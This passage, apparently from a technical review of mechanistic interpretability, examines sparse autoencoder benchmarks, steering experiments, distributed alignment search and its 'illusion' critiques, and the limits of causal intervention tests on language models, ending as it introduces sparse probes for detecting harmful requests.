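The output still combines two directions with the same two strengths, though the directions have changed. If the input encodes which word the model is reading, an SAE can still recover that information from the output. A real transformer also has nonlinear steps. In small experiments, the researchers found some evidence that random networks can even make activations sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the Pythia results.

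The paper revived the comparison with the dead salmon. In a forum thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, some people replied that they thought the conclusion was overblown. One argued that SAEs on random models mostly find features for single tokens. These are the easiest features to label, because "fires on this token" is a simple rule to test. The commenter noted that all three sample features from random models in the paper's appendix were of this kind.

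Another reply was that the control wasn't new. The thread quotes Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study, which included an SAE trained on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features fired on single tokens such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical markup, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. They concluded that the trained model had a richer structure than the text alone could provide.

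The Pythia experiment supports the first reply. The researchers measured how wide a range of tokens each feature fired on. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range, as one would expect if they were more abstract. In the random models, features in later layers still fired on only one or a few tokens. The researchers say that SAEs may learn more from trained models than from random ones, and they have since given the paper a more cautious title, though later papers still cite it as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*.

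The paper's position is therefore closer to its critics' than the salmon comparison suggests. An SAE that finds a feature for "span" in a random network may be describing that network correctly. But the average label score counts this feature as much as one for an abstract idea, so a dictionary made up mostly of single-word features can score as well as one with much more interesting features. Gerasimov and colleagues' test of stability across seeds was better at telling a trained GPT-2 from a random one.

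Tests with known answers can also show a large difference between trained and random networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues of transformers trained on the moves of chess games. The features of the best SAEs reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on a random network. Even this test needed a control, because SAEs on the trained model's first layer, which contained little information about the board, still scored 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted. When the researchers excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

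Language may be a harder case than chess. The Pythia researchers point out that many words and concepts are rare in text, while a useful chess idea such as a knight fork needn't be. Because text is already sparse in this way, an SAE can find features even in a model that has learned nothing.

### Comparing one SAE with another

Researchers also use benchmarks to decide which of two trained SAEs is better, which is harder than telling a trained one from a random one. SAEBench was built for such comparisons and covers more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Besides labels, sparse probing and causal editing, Chanin's audit covered three other tests:

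- *Sae-probes* is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5.
- *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained to recognise doctors from examples in which every doctor is a man. The score is the amount of bias that disappears when researchers switch off the features most associated with gender.
- *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) starts with a separate classifier for each of several professions. Researchers switch off the features that matter most to one classifier, and the score is the damage to that classifier minus the average damage to the others.

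Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the seed. For ordinary sparse probing with one feature, two SAEs' scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for a single comparison to be reliable. This is slightly more than the 0.03 gap between the trained and frozen SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' main result, although they averaged over three seeds. For sae-probes, a difference of 0.004 was enough.

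The next check used SynthSAEBench, the artificial data whose true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it and compared their test scores with how well their directions matched the true ones. A good test should rank the SAEs roughly by how well they match. Sparse probing mostly did, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 when it used 16 features. But it was too easy for the simplest concepts, where almost every SAE scored above 0.99 even though the average similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

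At TPP's standard setting, which switches off ten features, its scores had a correlation of about zero with true quality. SCR did reasonably well at ten features, with a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked an SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features switched off, its correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin couldn't check labels or causal editing this way, because artificial activations come without text or a language model.

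The last check followed SAEs for Gemma 2 2B during training, when scores should rise. With 500 features switched off, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on. For two of the four SAEs, SCR fell even at its standard setting. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

Scores on the remaining tests improved with training, but most of these tests were poor at telling similar SAEs apart. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the tests broadly agreed on their order (average rank correlation between tests: 0.44). For four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one setting, there was almost no agreement (0.08). Chanin trained each of these four with three seeds and calculated 34 scores per SAE. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the settings: four measures of reconstruction, two from sae-probes and one from causal editing. On several others, including ordinary sparse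 probing with one feature, a different setting scored best with each seed.

New SAE designs usually offer small improvements, so a researcher who runs the benchmark once may choose between them largely by chance. Chanin suggests using more datasets, which worked for sae-probes. Reconstruction measures are already far more precise than the others, but they also most obscured the failures on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

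## Does changing a feature change what the model does?

Steering tests a feature's direction, which labels and sparse probing don't, as Chanin's audit showed. If adding the direction of a "coffee" feature makes a model write about coffee, that direction affects the output, whatever the feature's label score.

### The steering procedure

Researchers who steer with an SAE often follow Templeton and colleagues' method:

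1. Encode the activation x and decode the result, which gives the reconstruction x̂.
2. Calculate the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change the chosen feature's value from z to α, leave the other features as they are, and decode again.
4. Add e to the new reconstruction and let the model continue from there.

Without the last step, the model would also lose everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and nobody could separate that loss from the effect of the feature. With it, the other features and the error cancel out, and the procedure comes down to

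new activation = x + (α − z)d

where d is the feature's direction. If the feature has a value of 2 and the researcher sets it to 10, the activation moves by 8d. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, which researchers call *ablation*. A simpler method adds a fixed multiple of d, whatever the value of z.

### Detecting an input and driving an output

Automatic labels usually describe only when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Suppose a feature fires after "cup of" and makes "coffee" and "tea" more likely to come next. It needs one description of when it fires and another of its effect on the output, and a labelling model given only the activating texts may well omit the second.

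*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) credits Arad and colleagues with distinguishing *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from *output features*, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Arad and colleagues also proposed an *output score* for finding output features. A researcher picks a few tokens that the feature's direction promotes, then turns the feature up. The score is roughly the increase in probability of the likeliest of those tokens, if they are already near the top of the model's ranking.

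Liu and Deng looked for both roles in the weights, without running any text through the model. They multiplied a feature's encoder weights by a token's input embedding to measure how strongly that token tends to turn the feature on, and multiplied the feature's direction by the readout to find which next tokens the feature promotes. If the top tokens on the input or output side form a coherent group, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", the feature has a recognisable role on that side.

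In Llama 3.1 8B, coherent groups of input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Coherent groups of output tokens were almost absent in the first layers, but more than half of the features in the last layer had one. The two Gemma 2 models didn't show this difference between early and late layers, probably because they use the same weights for embeddings and readout.

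To test how features affect the model's output, Liu and Deng removed features that had a coherent group of output tokens and measured how much the score of each feature's top token changed. For comparison, they removed another feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had no coherent group. Removing the feature with a coherent group had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for these features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text that activated it most, so its effect on typical text is probably smaller.

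On average, only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models had a coherent group of output tokens. The exact share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting examples. The remaining features may still affect what the model does. For example, a feature can change which earlier tokens the next attention layer draws on, which wouldn't show up in a list of the tokens it promotes.

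### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with ten other ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. It used two layers in each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and 500 concepts per layer, which were Neuronpedia's automatic labels for SAE features.

For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary requests, such as a question about travel, while the researchers steered it. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it responded to the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

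score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the request scores 0. The researchers used half of the requests to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other half to calculate the score.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
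| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of additional weights on examples. The other methods in the table add a single direction to the activation. *Difference in means* computes this direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses examples to learn a direction that both detects and produces the concept.

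The ratings are whole numbers, so the lowest possible score above zero is 1. An average SAE score of about 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers got a zero for at least one of the concept, the request and fluency.

ReFT-r1's result suggests that adding a single direction isn't the main problem. For many of these concepts, some direction steered reasonably well, but the SAE feature with the matching label was less effective. ReFT-r1 did have an important advantage, because it was trained specifically for steering on 144 examples per concept, while the SAE feature was chosen only by its label.

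When Wu and colleagues also used the examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Probes were among the best methods for detecting the concepts but steered worse than the SAE. Both results fit the distinction between input and output features, because a direction that separates texts well may not change the output in the intended way.

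A low score on the benchmark could be due to either a bad feature or a bad label. For example, steering for coffee with the mislabelled "coff" feature would probably fail even if the feature captures something real. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor performance is at least partly due to the labels, which are often shallow and focused on individual words.

Changing SAE features controls a model less effectively than prompting does, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use SAEs for control. It is much weaker evidence against the features as descriptions, because the model was trained to follow instructions but not to respond sensibly to a large artificial change in one layer.

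### A better result for SAEs

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied in defence of SAEs with *Steering LLMs?*, which reported a better result. They labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. Users had tagged these posts with topics such as "baseball", so they didn't need a language model to infer what the texts had in common.

For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired, and predicted that the post had a given tag if that share was above a threshold. They scored each feature-tag pair with a version of the F1 score adjusted for how common the tag was. They dropped tags with too few posts and features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs.

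These features were tested on Gemma 2 9B with AxBench's scoring. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly, but a feature labelled "alcohol" made it add a warning to drink responsibly. Another feature, labelled "dinosaur", made it include "Dino Academy" and "Fossil Hunters" among its suggested names for a YouTube channel about graduate school applications.

On several forums, the average score was about the same as that of the LoRA baseline from AxBench, but lower than that of prompting. On the concept rating alone, the features came close to prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases where the judge's scores were too low. When they increased a feature labelled "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

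Some SAE features steer much better than the AxBench average in these results, but this doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA on the same task, because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange labels, possibly because those labels are simpler, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

Another important difference is how the features were chosen. AxBench sampled its concepts from the available labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 pairs per forum from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Their method is a sensible way to find out whether good steering features exist, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a feature for a particular concept, because that concept may not be among the 50.

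The strength of the steering is less likely to explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength separately for each feature, and according to Wu and colleagues, AxBench also chose it separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, describe AxBench as having used one value for all features. AxBench changed a feature by adding a multiple of its direction, while Jørgensen and Hansen set the feature to a fixed value. This difference probably doesn't explain the improvement either, because setting a fixed value gave lower scores in AxBench's own comparison.

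To separate the effect of the labels from that of selection, Jørgensen and Hansen took the features their method had selected and restored their Neuronpedia labels. These features still steered better than randomly chosen ones, even without the output-score filter, so part of the gain came from selection. The filter added only a little. The new labels seem to have helped as well, because the gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating was much smaller with them than with Neuronpedia's. The experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the gain came from each.

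The method also didn't work everywhere. Jørgensen and Hansen tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with a public set of SAEs and couldn't steer that model well.

### Do SAEs with better labels steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs across three models, five SAE types and six sparsity levels. They gave each SAE an average label score and an average AxBench steering score, using 100 labelled features. If SAEs with better labels also steer better, the two scores should rank the SAEs in a similar order.

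An SAE's label score was only weakly correlated with its steering score. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so the SAE with the higher label score also had the higher steering score in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse ones.

Wang and colleagues then looked for features that steer well. They turned up one feature at a time, measured how much this changed the probability of the model's top prediction, and favoured features that changed it a lot in either direction. The labels play no part in this measure. These are the average steering scores:

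| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in top prediction | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

So selection can more than double the steering score without any new labels. The real gain may be somewhat smaller, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. The steering scores in the table are 13–41% higher with their method than with the output score. The 52.52% improvement they report is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection.

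On Gemma 2 9B, selection raised the score only to 0.289, about half of AxBench's LoRA baseline. This suggests that the reply's labels, or the easier topics they named, also made a difference. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different SAEs and the reply selected its features much more strictly.

After selection, the correlation between label scores and steering scores fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This result compares whole SAEs, so features with better labels may still steer better within a single SAE. But someone who picks an SAE for its label scores can't expect it to be the best one for steering.

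Researchers can also estimate a feature's effect before changing it. The model's *gradient* gives how much an output would change with a small change in each number of the activation. Suppose a feature has a value of 2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient is (0.5, −1). Removing the feature changes the activation by (−1.2, −1.6), so the estimated change in the output is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, which suggests that the active feature was lowering the output.

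Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by how its activations relate to the answer hardly changed this probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this case afterwards as an illustration. But across four model–SAE pairs, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on how the feature's activation varied with the output.

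### One feature with different effects

Steering with a feature works best if the feature has much the same effect in every text. Hoang and colleagues tested whether features are this consistent, using three types of SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same feature across many texts and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few features produced changes that all pointed in the same direction in the space of token scores.

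Hoang and colleagues distinguish *value-like* features, which carry a particular piece of information, from *pointer-like* features, which support an operation on whatever the text contains. In one of their tasks, the model reads a string of random words in which a phrase is followed by "enlarged", and has to repeat "enlarged" when the phrase appears again. Removing a feature that helps with the copying should lower the score of "enlarged" in this text, but of a different word in a text where that word has to be repeated. No single direction in the token scores describes both effects, even though the feature does the same job in both texts.

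The pointer-like features mostly had scattered effects of this kind. Value-like features, which the researchers found with questions about which country a city is in, more often had effects with some common structure, but even these usually varied along several directions. The two groups aren't perfectly matched, since the researchers selected them by different methods and found thousands of value-like features but at most a few dozen pointer-like ones per task. Still, the results suggest one reason a feature can affect what the model does and yet be nearly useless for steering.

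### Steering with many features

Another way to steer is to combine features instead of looking for a single good one. Morise (2026) did this in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, using the narrow task of writing a question about a given topic. Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B towards one of seven kinds of question, such as those about causes, evidence or alternatives.

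Morise collected at least 10,000 examples of each of seven kinds of question and measured how often every SAE feature fired on them. An algorithm then chose features and strengths to shift the firing rates towards those of the target kind, while limiting the shift away from other text. For four of the seven kinds, the best setting produced the intended kind of question more than 90% of the time. The method worked better than an instruction in the prompt for five of the seven kinds, on both Llama and Gemma 2 9B. At high strengths, the questions became less fluent or stopped being proper questions.

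The Llama result is notable because Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer that model well with single features, although Morise trained a new SAE for it. The result is less relevant to the reliability of individual features, because the algorithm never used their labels and a combination can work even if no feature in it has a clear meaning. The steering baseline was also SAE-based, so the comparison doesn't show how much the SAE adds over, for example, a simple difference in means.

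### Steering and normal use

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering can confirm a label because steering is an experiment on the model, so its results, unlike those for the neurons in BERT, can't come from an odd choice of texts. That is a good argument about what the direction does when someone adds it, but the model may not ordinarily use the direction for the same purpose.

Steering can change a model's output through an activation value that the model never uses on ordinary text. Suppose two models each have a two-number activation, and the second number is always 0 on ordinary text. Model A outputs the first number, and model B outputs the first number plus 100 times the second. The models behave identically on ordinary text, but adding 1 to the second number raises model B's output by 100 and leaves model A's unchanged.

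Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. When an intervention moves the activation in a direction that the observed texts don't vary along, no amount of data about those texts can determine its effect. In their experiments, nearly all of the average steering change lay outside the variation they had observed. But they had at most eleven texts in each group, and the activations of eleven texts can vary along at most ten of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A larger sample would cover more dimensions, so the measurement doesn't show that steering moves activations outside their natural range.

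Intervention results also call for caution because strong interventions, like the one behind Golden Gate Claude, can push a model into states that no text would produce. Jørgensen and Hansen changed the "alcohol" feature at every token, including those where it would normally be off. A question about French greetings would not normally activate that feature, so the warning about drinking shows what the direction can do, but not what it does when the model processes text about wine.

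Removing a feature on text where it is naturally active is better evidence of normal use, because the feature was already part of the model's computation. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes 303 such removals in Pythia-410M. The more active a feature was, the more its removal changed the model's predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.896. Some of this correlation is expected because removing a more active feature changes the activation more. The measure also covers only the size of the effect, so a strongly active feature can have a large effect on the predictions and still do something its label doesn't mention.

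## Can a search for causal features find structure that is not there?

People who use SAEs collect features first and test their effects afterwards. In the main alternative, a researcher starts with a guess about an intermediate step in the model's computation, then looks for the part of the activation that carries it.

### Swapping values between two inputs

Suppose a model answers "2 * (3 + 5) =" with 16, and a researcher suspects that a particular activation holds the inner sum, 8. To test this, the researcher runs the model on "3 * (2 + 1) =", where the inner sum is 3, and saves the same activation. The researcher then runs the first problem again with the saved activation in place of the original. If the guess is right, the model multiplies 2 by 3 and answers 6.

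This test is called an *interchange intervention*, or activation patching. It is informative because other hypotheses predict different answers. If the activation held nothing relevant, the answer would stay at 16. If it held the outer multiplier, the answer would be 3 × 8 = 24, and if it held both numbers, the answer would be 9. A single answer of 6 could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

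An activation usually holds many things at once, so swapping all of it is crude. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which directions to swap:

new b = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Here b is the activation on the first input (the *base*) and s is the activation on the second (the *source*), each a list of n numbers. R is a matrix whose d rows are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. Rb and Rs give the positions of the two activations along these directions. Rᵀ, the transpose of R, turns the difference between these positions back into a change to an activation's n numbers.

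For example, let R have the single row (0.6, 0.8), with b = (1, 0) and s = (0, 2). Then Rb is 0.6 and Rs is 1.6, so the activation moves by 1 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), from (1, 0) to (1.6, 0.8). Its position along that direction now matches the source's, and its position at right angles to it hasn't changed.

Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts R until the outputs after swapping match the hypothesis. Unlike an SAE's loss, the loss in DAS measures what a direction does to the output, so DAS is less likely to return a direction that detects a concept but can't produce it. But because DAS is trained on this effect, the effect can't also serve as an independent check. DAS also can't discover a variable that nobody has proposed.

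### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a search can create the variable it is looking for. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output by way of three hidden numbers:

hidden numbers = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third number carries the signal. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is *dormant*.

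If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third number, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the difference in the disconnected first number pushes the dormant second number to 2, a value it never takes on any input.

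Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Other researchers had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use the signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

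The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What was swapped | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
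| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected. The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original MLP direction. They expect such directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

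### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these directions are real structure and in no way an illusion. They have a stake in the method. Christopher Potts, a co-author of the reply, helped develop both interchange interventions and DAS, and several of the group later built AxBench. However, Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the criticism, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

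Part of the disagreement is mathematical. Wu and colleagues tested the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer, by removing its disconnected part. The output ignores any change along (0, −1, 2), because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0, so part of the direction (0, 0, 1) counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this new direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the test.

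The 20% figure holds only if the shortened direction is left at its shorter length. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the output to exactly 5 in this network, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse. Either way, the test can't separate the two directions in the toy network. With rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction passes too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the good direction keeps. In GPT-2, the test did separate the MLP direction from the residual stream direction, and there the earlier study gave independent reasons to expect a difference.

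The two groups also interpret the same GPT-2 result differently. Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find anything. In their own run, the rate was about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. The model's average preference for the correct name was about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of it (on the logarithmic scale they use) would leave about 6 to 1, which is a large shift even though the answer stays the same.

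Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, in which the critics trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. This training may have produced a direction that only returns the other answer in the pair. The objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new names, objects, places and sentence templates for testing.

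The rest of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. In the toy network, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. Someone could describe the network as having two extra pathways that always cancel, or as having no extra pathway. Both descriptions predict every output, including the outputs after swaps. Makelov and colleagues admit that a "true" explanation is hard to define, but they think near-perfect cancellation is unlikely to be common in real models, especially since it turns up with random weights. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of such cancellation as an interesting discovery about the network.

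Whether to include the dormant pathway depends on the purpose of the explanation. An explanation of how GPT-2 picks a name in ordinary text can leave it out, but one that covers what an intervention could make the model do should include it.

### When a part does more than the whole

The learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole activation that contains it (123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this is common and traces most of it to how DAS is trained.

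They proved that if you split an activation into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the toy network the sum is exact. The third number contributes +4 and the other two directions contribute +4 and −4, for a total of +4.

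The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding a bigger effect, so it favours directions that leave out the opposing part. In the toy network, the single direction with the largest effect is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Swapping along it gives an output of 9.3, although the source input was 5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS at the last state before the output in fourteen models. When they trained it to match the size of the effect of changing the whole input, most of its excess effect over swapping the whole activation disappeared. With the usual objective, DAS also had a larger effect than the whole-activation swap at most places inside the networks, including some where the swap had no significant effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks such methods partly by the size of their effects, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. By this analysis,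 the higher score is not evidence that DAS isolates the concept better.

However, aiming for the right size doesn't solve the earlier problem. In the toy network, the third number and the dormant pathway both produce exactly 5, so the corrected objective doesn't distinguish between them.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the activation before swapping part of it, which assumes that the variable lies along straight directions. A more flexible map could capture a variable that the model might store in a more complicated way. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative if there is no limit on the map.

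Their theorem allows any reversible function in place of the rotation. It says that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
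- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The arithmetic example shows roughly why this works. Because each activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can recover the input "3 * (2 + 1)", calculate 3 and put it in a coordinate labelled "inner sum". After the swap, the reverse map can return an activation that makes the network answer 6. The swap then succeeds even if the network never calculates an inner sum, because the map calculates it instead.

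The theorem only establishes that such a map exists, and finding one could be impractical. But Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia models for the task of completing sentences with the right name, and reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, their most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only started to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

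This is a serious problem for unrestricted maps, but it doesn't refute DAS, because the theorem doesn't cover rotations. Restricting the maps to linear ones still needs its own justification. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more convincing but say they can't justify this formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly defends the assumption that causal variables are stored linearly, arguing that nobody has yet found one that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Some variables need more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, but DAS can handle these by swapping the whole plane that contains the circle. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations, so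 the assumption isn't safe for every network.

### Activations that no input produces

A swap combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the result may be unlike anything the model produces by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues, again including Potts, prove that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Enough swaps will also produce a point outside any other shape, except a box lined up with the axes.

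Grant and colleagues also took measurements in language models and found that DAS, SAE reconstructions and adding an average difference between two groups all moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

Such a shift isn't always harmful. In the toy network, both swaps gave hidden numbers that no input produces, since every input gives numbers of the form (x, 0, x). In (1, 0, 5), the first number doesn't match the third, but the output ignores the first number. In (3, 2, 1), the unnatural second number produces the entire effect. Grant and colleagues call the first kind of shift harmless and the second pernicious, because the second can confirm a hypothesis through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A shift can also change behaviour in another context that the researcher never tests.

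Whether a shift matters depends on the claim. Someone who claims that the model ordinarily produces the output this way has to rule out that the shift activated a dormant pathway. Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS training that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones. The term reduced the shift in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. They present it as a first step, and it penalises harmless shifts as well as harmful ones.

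### Random models and new cases

DAS's developers use two main safeguards against false discoveries. They run the same search on a network with random weights, as in the null tests of SAEs, and they test the learned directions on cases not used in training. Sutter and colleagues' results support the second safeguard, because their flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training.

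Test results depend heavily on how new the test cases are. The same maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. For a small task, a researcher might train on every possible case, which gives the best coverage but leaves no new cases for testing.

Generalisation does not rule out a dormant pathway either. The MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect on new names and new sentence templates because the pathway it activated works for those too. Randomising the whole network might also fail to expose the pathway, since this would destroy the later heads that respond to name order, and the search would probably fail without them. Randomising only the MLP was more revealing, because the search still succeeded even though the MLP could not have learned anything.

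Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for a direction in the residual stream, which everything passed on at a given token has to go through, and then checking which components write to that direction and which read from it. Their residual stream direction did well on this check. The heads already known to signal name order wrote to it, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the later heads were most sensitive to. But they could make this comparison only because other researchers had already worked out by hand how GPT-2 does the task.

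## Do features do better than simple probes, and what are they good for?

Researchers had worked out by other means how GPT-2 picks a name, so they could check features against that account. They have no such independent account for most of what a language model does. In 2025 several groups therefore tried a more practical test. If an SAE finds the concepts a model works with, those concepts ought to help with some task people already care about.

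### Why a few features might beat a probe

The task that got the most attention was detection. An ordinary probe calculates a score from an activation x:

score = w·x + b

Training on labelled examples sets one weight in w for each number in the activation. Researchers call this a *dense* probe, because it can draw on all the numbers at once. A *sparse SAE probe* uses the values of only k chosen features instead:

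score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + b

Dense probes can fit more patterns in their training data, which can be a weakness. Suppose all harmful requests in the training data are instructions, while many of the harmless ones are questions. A dense probe can learn to treat a question mark as a sign of harmlessness. This improves its score on any test drawn from the same data, but it will miss harmful questions elsewhere. A probe that can use only a few features, one of which tracks harmful intent, should gain little by using another to detect question marks.

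Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an experiment in March 2025 comparing dense probes with sparse SAE probes. Before running it, they expected dense probes to perform better on familiar data and thought SAE probes might perform better on unfamiliar data.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

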